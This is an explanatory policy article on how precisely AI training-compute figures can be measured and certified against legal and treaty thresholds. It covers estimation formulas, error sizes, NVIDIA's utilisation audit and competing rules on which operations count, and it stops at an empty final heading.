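# Error tolerances and materiality in certified AI training-compute figures

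## What the certificate would say and why its precision matters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. Laws in the European Union and the United States use it to identify models whose developers have special duties, and several draft treaties would ban all training above a set amount. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication performed by a chip. It measures the amount of work, not speed. The numbers in the laws run to 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) and more, and developers estimate their totals rather than count each operation.

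A compute certificate would require a named executive, the certifying officer, to sign that estimate as true, and the officer could face prosecution if it were false. As of October 2026, no international agreement with such a certificate is known to be in force, so what follows is an analysis of a proposal, not a description of existing law.

Suppose a treaty forbids training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company officer certifies that her company's model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but a year later a second count gives 1.1 × 10^25. The first figure is 10% under the limit and the second is 10% over it. They differ by 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22% of the certified figure. The officer may have made an error, she and the inspectors may disagree about the rules, or she may have committed a crime.

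The two numbers alone are not enough to settle the question. The answer also depends on which operations the treaty counts, what records the company kept, what the officer knew on the day she signed, and whether the second count is any more accurate than the first. If each count is accurate to within 20% of its own value, the first is compatible with anything from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 and the second with anything from 8.8 × 10^24 to 1.32 × 10^25. These ranges overlap on both sides of the limit, so the model may never have exceeded it.

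### The terms, and four ways to reach the same gap

A threshold is the number of operations at which a duty or a ban begins. The certified figure is whatever the officer signs as true. It can be a single number ("9 × 10^24"), a range ("between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25") or an upper limit ("below 10^25"). A later count of 9.8 × 10^24 would contradict only the single number. The counting convention is the rule for which operations belong in the total. A misstatement is a reported figure that departs from what the rules required, whether or not anyone was at fault.

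Tolerance is the largest gap between the reported and the true figure that a rule accepts. Materiality is the test of whether a misstatement is important enough to have legal consequences. A 50% error in the figure for a small model would exceed most tolerances without being material, while a 5% error can be material if it puts the reported figure on the wrong side of a ban's compute threshold.

The officer's gap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could have at least four causes (the numbers here are invented for the example).

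**Measurement uncertainty** is the range of plausible figures that remains even when everybody has done the work properly. One common method of estimating compute multiplies the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed by utilisation, the share of that speed they achieved. If the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the model took 9 × 10^24 at 36% utilisation and 1.1 × 10^25 at 44%. If the company had no complete log of utilisation and chose 36% for sound reasons, nobody did anything wrong, and the true value may never be known.

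**A blunder** is a mistake that someone could have caught by checking the company's own records. For example, an engineer might leave one data centre's logs out of the sum, making the total 2 × 10^24 FLOP too low. Unlike the utilisation problem, this one has a right answer, which anyone who redoes the sum from the full logs will find.

**A disagreement over counting** can arise even when the records are perfect and both sides accept them. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025 to explain the EU's rules, the European Commission tells developers to count the operations used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produced), including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning,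 reinforcement learning or other material modification, and does not mention synthetic data. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data and 9 × 10^24 on everything else has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 under the European reading and could at least argue for 9 × 10^24 under wording like California's.

**Deceit** is the case in which the officer knew of the higher figure and signed the lower one. It differs from the other three cases in her state of mind, which drafts and messages can reveal but the number itself never can.

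Real cases will mix deception with measurement uncertainty or a choice of counting convention. An officer may choose 36% because it fits under the limit, or adopt, without disclosing it, a counting convention that she expects inspectors to reject. A tolerance therefore cannot by itself separate honest gaps from dishonest ones. It suits measurement uncertainty, and the 30% margin that the Commission accepts would cover the whole gap in the example. But a treaty that allowed every gap of that size, whatever its cause, would also allow a deliberate 22% misstatement.

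### Where the thresholds stand

The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Commission has enforced these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, on the timetable in its guidelines.

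The American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

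The most convenient comparison of the treaty proposals is *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten, two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory. It examines eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four contain thresholds: Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, all from 2025. The other four deal with verification methods and don't specify a threshold. The paper distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is forbidden, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

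| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | What applies above it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, notice to the Commission, extra duties | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publication and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publication and incident reporting; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Law, with effect from January 2027 |
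| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 / 10^24 | Monitoring / prohibition | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 / 10^27 | Licence / prohibition | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^25 / 10^27 | Licence / prohibition | Proposal |

The thresholds for the proposed bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues also propose a separate ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23. The units differ slightly. California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations", while the European threshold covers only floating-point operations.

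Whether the discrepancy between the officer's two figures matters depends on which rule in the table applies. It doesn't matter in California, where even the higher count reaches only 11% of the threshold, or under the limit of Scher and colleagues, because the officer's own number already puts the model nine times over it. Under the proposal of Al Ramiah and colleagues, the second count makes a lawful training run a forbidden one, and under the other two proposals it makes the run unlicensed.

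Europe's compute threshold is less strict than a ban. A developer whose model is above it may still argue that the model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as presenting such a risk. But a developer that fails to give the Commission a required notification can be fined, so it still matters which side of the threshold a model is on.

### Self-reports, signatures and what a certificate would add

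All of this depends on what developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, US federal and British arrangements and found that none had an independent technical way to check a reported compute figure, or to check whether a developer had disclosed the relevant training runs.

The European procedure is the most demanding of those now in force. A developer must estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how it was estimated. Otherwise, the developer files nothing but monitors its compute use.

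California and New York require less. A developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and its transparency report must then cover items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Neither California's statute nor the amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the report to include the compute figure. New York's disclosure statement for large developers covers owners, addresses and contact persons. The new office that receives it may demand further information, and the text doesn't bar it from asking about compute. Both states also sort developers by annual revenue, with a line at $500 million. It is a little odd that accountants have long practice in auditing revenue but not the operation count, which decides whether the law applies at all.

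Both states prohibit developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or their own safety frameworks, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition does not mention training compute, and neither statute defines "materially". Civil penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

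None of the three statutes requires a named executive to sign the compute figure. The nearest precedent is the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed that September. Under the bill's April 2024 text, developers would have sent annual certification reports to a new state division, which would have reviewed them and published summaries. In Koopmanschap and Barten's tables of treaty proposals, five of the eight proposals include some reporting of compute usage, but the tables have no category for a certificate that an officer signs.

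Most obviously, the signature would make a person liable to prosecution. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a person who could be prosecuted can insist on seeing the logs before signing. A less obvious gain is that developers who claim to be under the limit would also have to give a figure. The European procedure collects figures only from developers who expect to cross the threshold. That is tolerable when crossing brings paperwork, but much less so when crossing is forbidden. Under a ban, every certificate would show a number below the threshold, whether or not it was honest.

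An officer's signature would not make the compute figure more accurate. The risk of prison cannot recover a utilisation log that nobody kept, but it gives the company a reason to keep logs in future.

### Why a fixed limit magnifies small errors

A developer's legal position changes abruptly when training compute crosses a threshold such as 10^25 operations, although nothing changes abruptly inside the model. Depending on the rule, the developer goes from having no obligations to having many, or from being allowed to train the model to being prohibited from doing so. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the governor's expert group, describes thresholds in general as often imperfect but necessary, and says lawmakers should be able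 to revise them.

The importance of an error therefore depends on how close the reported figure is to the limit. If R is the reported figure and T the limit, an understatement hides a breach only if the true figure exceeds R by more than (T − R)/R. For the officer's 9 × 10^24 under a limit of 10^25, that margin is 11%. At 9.9 × 10^24 it is 1%. At 5 × 10^24 the true figure would have to be more than double the reported one, and at 10^24 more than ten times. Likewise, a developer that notified the Commission of 4 × 10^25 FLOP but used 6 × 10^25 exceeded its reported figure by 50%, yet it owes the same duties because both figures are above the limit.

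Under a ban, compute figures will tend to cluster just below the limit, because a developer that wants the strongest model it may lawfully train will plan the run to end there. At that distance, an ordinary error in the figure can determine whether the model is judged to be over the limit.

The Commission asks for two significant digits, which rounds both 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^25. This does little harm in a European notification, because the developer is declaring that it meets the threshold. But a certificate exists to state that a model stayed within 10^25, and rounding figures this close to the limit would hide whether it did.

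An error in a figure well below a threshold can also matter later, because the European and American thresholds apply to a running total that includes the developer's later training. Suppose a company reports 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 6 × 10^24. The error is large, but it makes no difference at first because both figures are below the threshold of 10^25. The next year the company uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, measures that part perfectly, and adds it to the old figure. The officer then certifies a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

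## How training compute is measured and how large the errors are

Developers estimate training compute in two main ways. The hardware-based estimate uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. The architecture-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. The European Commission accepts either, or any other method that the developer judges accurate to within the 30% margin. A developer with complete records should be able to get within about 10%. Outsiders who guess some of the inputs can be off by a factor of two. One wrong entry in a formula can cause an even larger error, even when the developer knows its own systems well.

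### Counting from the chips

The Commission's formula for the hardware-based estimate is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation.

One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds, on NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so at full speed the total would have been 1.32 × 10^24 operations. The Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 6.6 × 10^23. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

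Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to determine. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for another calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. An outsider has to pick a number from that range, but a developer can calculate utilisation from its logs. To get the model FLOP utilisation, it multiplies the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the cluster processes each second by the operations the model requires for each token, then divides by the combined peak speed of the chips.

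### Counting from the model

The architecture-based formula is

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from following one parameter through one token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how to change the model to reduce its error. For each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

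The factor of 6 in the formula applies only to parameters being trained. Generating text requires only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Frozen parameters require 4 FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer therefore has to apply the formula to each phase of training separately.

Recomputation can also raise the number from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. A chip normally stores the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass, but it can save memory by discarding them and calculating them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP, or a third of the original work. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a training-time formula from NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software that uses 8. Model FLOP utilisation leaves recomputation out, so the same training run can have two correct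 utilisation figures. One counts the operations the model required, the other counts the larger number the chips performed, and which one belongs in a certificate is a legal question.

In a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists the model Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The active parameters give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 13% of the European threshold. Using all 400 billion would wrongly give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times as much and well over the threshold.

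The two formulas are not independent if a developer calculates utilisation from the operations its model requires. When the developer multiplies that utilisation by the number of chips, their peak speed and the running time, the chips and their speed cancel out. This leaves tokens multiplied by operations per token, which is the architecture-based estimate. If the developer has the wrong number of operations per token, the two estimates will agree but both will be wrong. An independent check needs a measurement from the chips themselves.

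### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, to try both methods on it. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and its training data came to 15.6 trillion tokens, according to notes by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*. The simple formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

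Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's result with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in the text. That computation grows with the length of the text, although the number of parameters stays the same.

NVIDIA publishes a detailed formula for the model, which gives 2.65 × 10^12 operations per token for texts of 8,192 tokens. This is 9% more than the simple formula gives, and would make the total 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The correction varies between models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that the omitted attention operations are only about 2% of the total, because Beam's developer used a masking scheme that confines attention to single documents.

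Long texts are a bigger problem. Some of Llama's training used texts of 131,072 tokens, and by NVIDIA's formula the length-dependent part of attention takes more than half of all operations at that length. A developer that trained mainly on such texts and used 6 × P × D would leave out most of its operations. The Commission's guidelines include a test for when the length-dependent part is small enough to ignore: the number of parameters must be much greater than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. One-twelfth of 131,072 is about 11,000, and any commercial language model has far more parameters than that, so the test would never catch the problem.

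The hardware-based estimate starts from the 30.84 million hours on H100 chips that Meta reports. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. The estimate is this figure multiplied by utilisation, the fraction of full speed the chips actually achieved.

| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Epoch AI's suggested guess for large language models | 3.3 × 10^25 |
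| 34.5% | Value that would match the simple formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 37% | Value that would match the detailed count | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 38% | Meta's figure for the stage with long texts | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 43% | Meta's figure for a stage with 8,192-token texts | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 50% | Assumption in the Commission's examples | 5.5 × 10^25 |

The 30% comes from *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Meta's two figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With Meta's figures, the hardware-based estimate is 3% to 16% above the detailed count.

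Part of that gap may be time when the chips were running but not training at their normal pace. In the Beam report, utilisation was 21% in steady running but 18% when the average included the slow periods after restarts. A developer that multiplied all its chip-hours by the steady figure would overstate its compute by 17%. Such slow periods probably don't explain the whole gap for Llama, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that its frequent chip failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Meta's chip-hours may also include work outside the main training run.

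None of this affects Llama's legal position, because any utilisation between 10% and 90% leaves it above the European threshold and below the American ones. But for the officer with the figure of 9 × 10^24, a change in utilisation from 36% to 44% puts her model above the European threshold.

### How the errors combine

Both formulas are products, so if the relative errors in their factors are independent, the combined relative error is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the errors have a common cause and push the result in the same direction, they approximately add up, as long as they are small. The error sizes below are invented, but plausible for a developer with good logs and for an outsider working from press releases.

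| Input | Developer with logs | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (N) | 1% | 10% |
| Running time (L) | 2% | 10% |
| Peak speed (H) | 1% | 5% |
| Utilisation (U) | 5% | 30% |
| Combined, if independent | 5.6% | 34% |
| Combined, if shared | 9% | 55% |

If the developer's errors are independent, they combine to √(1² + 2² + 1² + 5²) = √31, or about 5.6%. Most of this comes from utilisation. Even if the developer knew the other three inputs perfectly, the combined error would only fall to 5%, so counting chips more carefully would help little until utilisation is known more precisely. The outsider's errors are large enough that adding them understates the worst case. Multiplying 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.3 gives 1.65, so the estimate could be 65% too high.

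Errors in the inputs often share a cause. If the same monitoring system misses some of the chips and some of the hours, both inputs are too low, so the errors cannot offset each other.

The same distinction matters over time, because independent errors average out during a long training run. If each day's estimate has an independent error of 10%, the total for 100 equal days has an error of only 1%. If a wrong formula makes every day's estimate wrong by the same 10%, the total is wrong by 10% too. Variation within a day also averages out if the log covers whole days. For example, Llama's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat, according to a passage from Meta's paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

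The architecture-based estimate has very little random error, because the developer knows the number of parameters exactly and can read the number of tokens from its logs. The main error comes from the factor of 6 by which the product of these two numbers is multiplied. That factor is too low for a model with ordinary attention. Since the direction of the error is known, it makes more sense to use the detailed formula than to widen the margin on both sides.

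### Mistakes that double the result

This arithmetic does not account for blunders. Chip makers list several peak speeds for the same chip, and it is easy to use the wrong one. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. Using the FP8 figure for a BF16 run doubles the estimate, which would raise Llama's from 4.2 × 10^25 to 8.3 × 10^25.

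Datasheets also quote speeds that assume sparsity, a technique in which half the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. This too can double the figure. These speeds are irrelevant to ordinary training, but Epoch AI points out that the datasheet for an older NVIDIA chip marks them only with an asterisk.

When a training run mixes number formats, the chip's peak speed should be averaged according to the time spent in each format. Suppose a chip performs half its operations at 989 trillion per second and half at 1,979 trillion. The slower half takes twice as long, so the correct average is about 1,319 trillion per second. The midpoint of the two speeds is 1,484 trillion, which is 12.5% too high.

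Peak speed and utilisation also have to come from the same source. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports that its H100s averaged 558 trillion operations per second. That is 56% of the datasheet's peak, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that an engineering handbook considers achievable. Both percentages are correct, but multiplying the 70% by the datasheet's peak gives an answer 24% too high. Datasheet peaks can also be inaccurate. *LLMQ* (2025) measured one NVIDIA chip at three-quarters of its advertised speed and another at 108%. An inaccurate peak does no harm if the developer logged the speed it achieved, because dividing by a peak and then multiplying by the same peak changes nothing, but it matters a lot if someone guessed the utilisation.

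Other mistakes are larger. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some measuring tools count the pair as a single operation, which halves the total. One of the Commission's example models made 164 passes through 61 billion training tokens. Anyone who counted only one pass would report less than 1% of the true figure.

Published sources contain slips of this kind too. The technology site Notebookcheck gave 39.3 million chip-hours as the figure for Llama 3.1 405B alone, but that was Meta's total for three Llama 3.1 models. Using it would inflate the estimate for the 405B model by 27%. Three of the Commission's own worked examples cut off digits instead of rounding, so that 1.56 × 10^23 appears as 1.5 × 10^23. This understates the figures by at most 4%, but the Commission asks developers to report this same number of digits.

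A tolerance wide enough to excuse a doubled figure would excuse almost anything.

### What NVIDIA found in its own records

The best evidence on how often such mistakes happen comes from NVIDIA. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares the utilisation that training software reported with a measurement from counters built into the chips. One counter records the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are busy, and the other records the clock speed. Multiplying the first by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed gives a utilisation figure without requiring any knowledge of the model.

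The counters were first tested on thousands of matrix multiplications with known answers. The raw readings were typically 1 to 2 percentage points too high, because chips pad matrices with zeros to fit fixed-size blocks and also do arithmetic on the padding. After a correction for the padding, at least 95% of the readings in every configuration were within 2 points of the correct answer.

The researchers then compared the two measurements on 608 real training jobs, which one research group had run on 8 to 5,888 H100s over two weeks in August and September 2025. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for the software and 25.0% for the counters, but in 21.8% of jobs the two figures differed by more than 10 percentage points. For a job with an average utilisation of 25%, 10 points is a relative error of 40%, which is more than the Commission's whole margin.

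The worst cases led the researchers to two errors in the software's formulas, which affected 82 jobs. One of these jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips. Its reported utilisation of 54.27% made it look like one of the most efficient jobs in the fleet, while the counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed its data to a quarter of its width before passing it to the experts, but the software counted operations as if the experts worked at full width. With the correct formula, the reported utilisation fell to 18.45%. Since the number of chips, the time and the peak speed were the same, a compute figure based on the original utilisation would have been 2.9 times the corrected one.

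The other error affected models that combined several types of layer. The software treated every layer as the standard type and reported 24.51%, compared with 15.56% from the counters. After the fix, the two figures agreed to within 4% on later runs of a similar model.

Without the 82 affected jobs, 16.7% of the remaining jobs still differed by more than 10 points. After correction for the known error, the figure for the 288-chip job was still 28% below the counters' reading.

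In another case, software reported 26% for an image and video model while the counters showed 34%, because the software's formula left out recomputation, the repeated forward pass. Including it raised the reported figure to 33%. Under a rule that excludes recomputation, the original 26% is the better figure, and the counters would overstate the model's compute by almost a third.

NVIDIA designs these chips and maintains the software, so few companies are better placed to get the number right. Its researchers also had no legal threshold to stay under. They trusted a formula that nobody had updated for a new type of model, and because the formula was in shared software, the same mistake was repeated across jobs. An officer could sign a number like 54.27% in good faith, even after asking several engineers to confirm it, because engineers using the same software would all get the same wrong answer.

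When NVIDIA reviewed the efficiency of its fleet, only about 20% of the workloads were reporting utilisation. Erben and colleagues reasonably expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute and efficiency because compute is so expensive, but NVIDIA's records were incomplete despite the same incentive.

There are reasons not to apply the 21.8% directly to certified figures. The counters themselves give only estimates, and the researchers were presenting them as a better tool than the software's figures, though their case is persuasive where a corrected formula closed the gap. The jobs were also mostly small compared with the training runs that a treaty would cover, and the two measurements agreed much more closely on larger jobs. Among jobs with at least 768 chips, the average difference was between 2% and 12% of the reported utilisation, depending on job size. In a month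 of training on 6,144 newer chips, the measurements agreed on average to within 1 percentage point. Companies probably also check their most expensive runs more carefully, and those are the runs an officer would have to certify.

### The factor of two

People often describe compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. That figure comes from researchers estimating other companies' models. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected compute figures for 123 AI models and allowed for uncertainty by multiplying each by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found when applying both estimation methods to "a few papers". Epoch AI's guide gives the largest difference as a factor of 1.7.

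Erben and colleagues repeat the factor of two, but they cite the 2022 work for it, and Heim and Sevilla co-wrote this study too. So several documents repeat the result of one small comparison without independently confirming it. The comparison also shows only how far apart two estimates were, and both could have been wrong in the same direction.

Errors of about a factor of two can be expected when outsiders estimate training compute, because they have to assume values for whatever a company doesn't disclose. If the company doesn't say which chip it used, Epoch AI suggests using the average speed of the chips in that year's papers. If it doesn't give the utilisation, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for a large language model. If the true utilisation were 60%, the estimate would be too low by a factor of two even if every other input were correct.

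A developer doesn't need to guess any of this, because it has the model, the token count, the record of which chips ran and when, and the speed of each training step. It can replace the factor of 6 with a detailed formula and compare the result with the chips' counters. Epoch AI recommends counting operations where possible, because utilisation is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method to regulators, because it is simple and doesn't require companies to reveal their designs. An officer has the information for both methods and should use both.

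The 6–9% differences for Llama and the results for NVIDIA's larger jobs suggest that a careful developer can know the compute of its main training run to within about 10%, once it has settled what to count. There is less evidence for the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates answers and then learns from them. Generating takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and learning takes 6, so the developer needs a separate token count for each. Erben and colleagues caution that both methods give only approximations, because details such as chip drivers and software optimisations change the true number of operations. They suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

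The Commission's 30% is generous by this standard, but it also has to cover estimates developers make before training finishes. For a certificate signed after training, with full logs, measurement uncertainty would hardly explain a 22% gap like the officer's. The gap would more likely come from a mistake in the records or the formula, or from a disagreement about which operations to count.

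## Which operations count towards the total

Building a model takes more computing than the main training run. A developer may also use another model to write training text, train helper models that customers never see, and run experiments that fail. Conventions differ on whether to count this work in the total, and one convention can give nearly twice the figure of another for the same model.

Four published conventions are detailed enough to compare. The European Commission's guidelines matter most in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them, although they aren't binding. The Commission formally adopted them in November 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

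Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research centre, proposed a narrower rule, counting only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or depends on the model's current state. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI developers, published its own recommendations in a short brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the broadest proposal, which is to count everything a developer spends on a project except free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

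| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counted | Counted | Implied | Counted |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Counted under the general rule | Counted | Not addressed | Counted |
| Private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not counted if reusable | Not addressed | Counted |
| Public synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted if reusable | Not addressed | Not counted, unless the developer recently released it |
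| Training a distillation teacher | Not counted | Not counted if the teacher is frozen | Not addressed | Counted, unless the teacher is a free public model |
| Training a reward model | Not counted | Not counted if the model is frozen | Not addressed | Counted |
| Discarded branches | Not counted if only people learned from them | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Recomputation | Not counted | No rule in the guidance annex | Not counted | Counted |
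| Merged models | All components added | Depends on the method | All components added if trained further together | Counted under the general rule |
| Safety-only work | Training counted, testing not | Training counted | Not addressed | Not counted, if justified |
| Numerical precision | All operations equal | All operations equal | All operations equal | Not addressed |

The European column lists what counts towards the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so a company may need two totals for one model.

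The California and New York statutes are much less detailed. Both count later training as well as the original run, but California has no rule for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before it was amended, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. It covered the smaller model because the larger one was a frontier model, and did not add their operations together.

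### Synthetic data

In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the best 10. The Commission had little choice about including synthetic data, since a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge the recital, but their principle would leave out all 100. They ask whether a computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating a finished dataset does neither, because other developers could train other models on it. Auditors would also struggle to tell which texts in a dataset are synthetic and which model generated them. And a company that makes its own data shouldn't have a higher total than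 one that buys the same data.

The point about bought data is fair, but a dataset is just as useful to the model trained on it even if others could reuse it. Erben and colleagues themselves cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with synthetic data, for about 2% more compute. If the compute used to generate such data isn't counted, a developer can make a model much more capable while barely raising its certified figure.

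The Commission's rule exempts failed experiments in synthetic data generation if the developer discards the results. A developer that keeps 10 samples out of 100 must count the compute used to generate all 100, but it would count none if it rejected the whole batch as a failed experiment. The total therefore depends on where one experiment ends and the next begins, and the guidelines have no test for that.

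The exemption for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission exempts this data because public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. But a company could put its own dataset online and exclude the compute used to generate it, even though the model would be the same. To prevent this sort of manoeuvre, Casper and colleagues propose counting anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began.

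### Reinforcement learning and helper models

Rollouts are the attempts at a task that a model generates during reinforcement learning. A total that leaves them out could miss most of the operations. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11, or 540 times fewer, to train on it. They count both, because the moves depended on the state of the program at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program.

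The problem with this test is that the same output can be either a rollout or synthetic data. The compute used to generate a model's answers counts if the model trains on them immediately, but probably doesn't if the developer stores them to train next year's model. A developer under a strict compute limit would have an obvious reason to store the answers.

Distillation trains a model, the student, on the outputs of another model, the teacher. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues also exclude it, but they count the compute used to run the teacher when it supplies "soft labels" (the probabilities it assigns to possible answers) as the student trains.

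Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used to train the teacher model. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a direct cost of less than $6 million for its model V3. That figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that V3 had learned from. A company that wanted a low certified figure could do the same on purpose, by using a lot of compute to train a teacher and then much less to train a student.

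Including teachers makes the total harder to calculate, though. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count the same pre-training twice. If a teacher has five students, the rule must also specify whether its compute is counted in full in each student's total or split among them. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer may not know how much compute it used. Casper and colleagues would allow a reasonable estimate in that case, based for example on the market price of computing, but an officer might hesitate to sign one under threat of prison.

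Even the European rule on teacher models has produced different readings. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines count the original model's compute when a developer distils or compresses that model into a smaller version. But the guidelines' annex lists the training of parent models among the items that developers need not include. Both readings have some basis, because the Commission also treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model.

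A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and the Commission excludes the operations used to train it. Helper models of this kind may not affect the total much. For the open model Tülu 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of training on pairs of better and worse answers took 5 × 10^20 operations, including the helper model's share, or about one eighty-thousandth of the operations in the original training. A large reward model, or one that scores answers many times, could require far more operations.

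### Failed runs, recomputation and merged models

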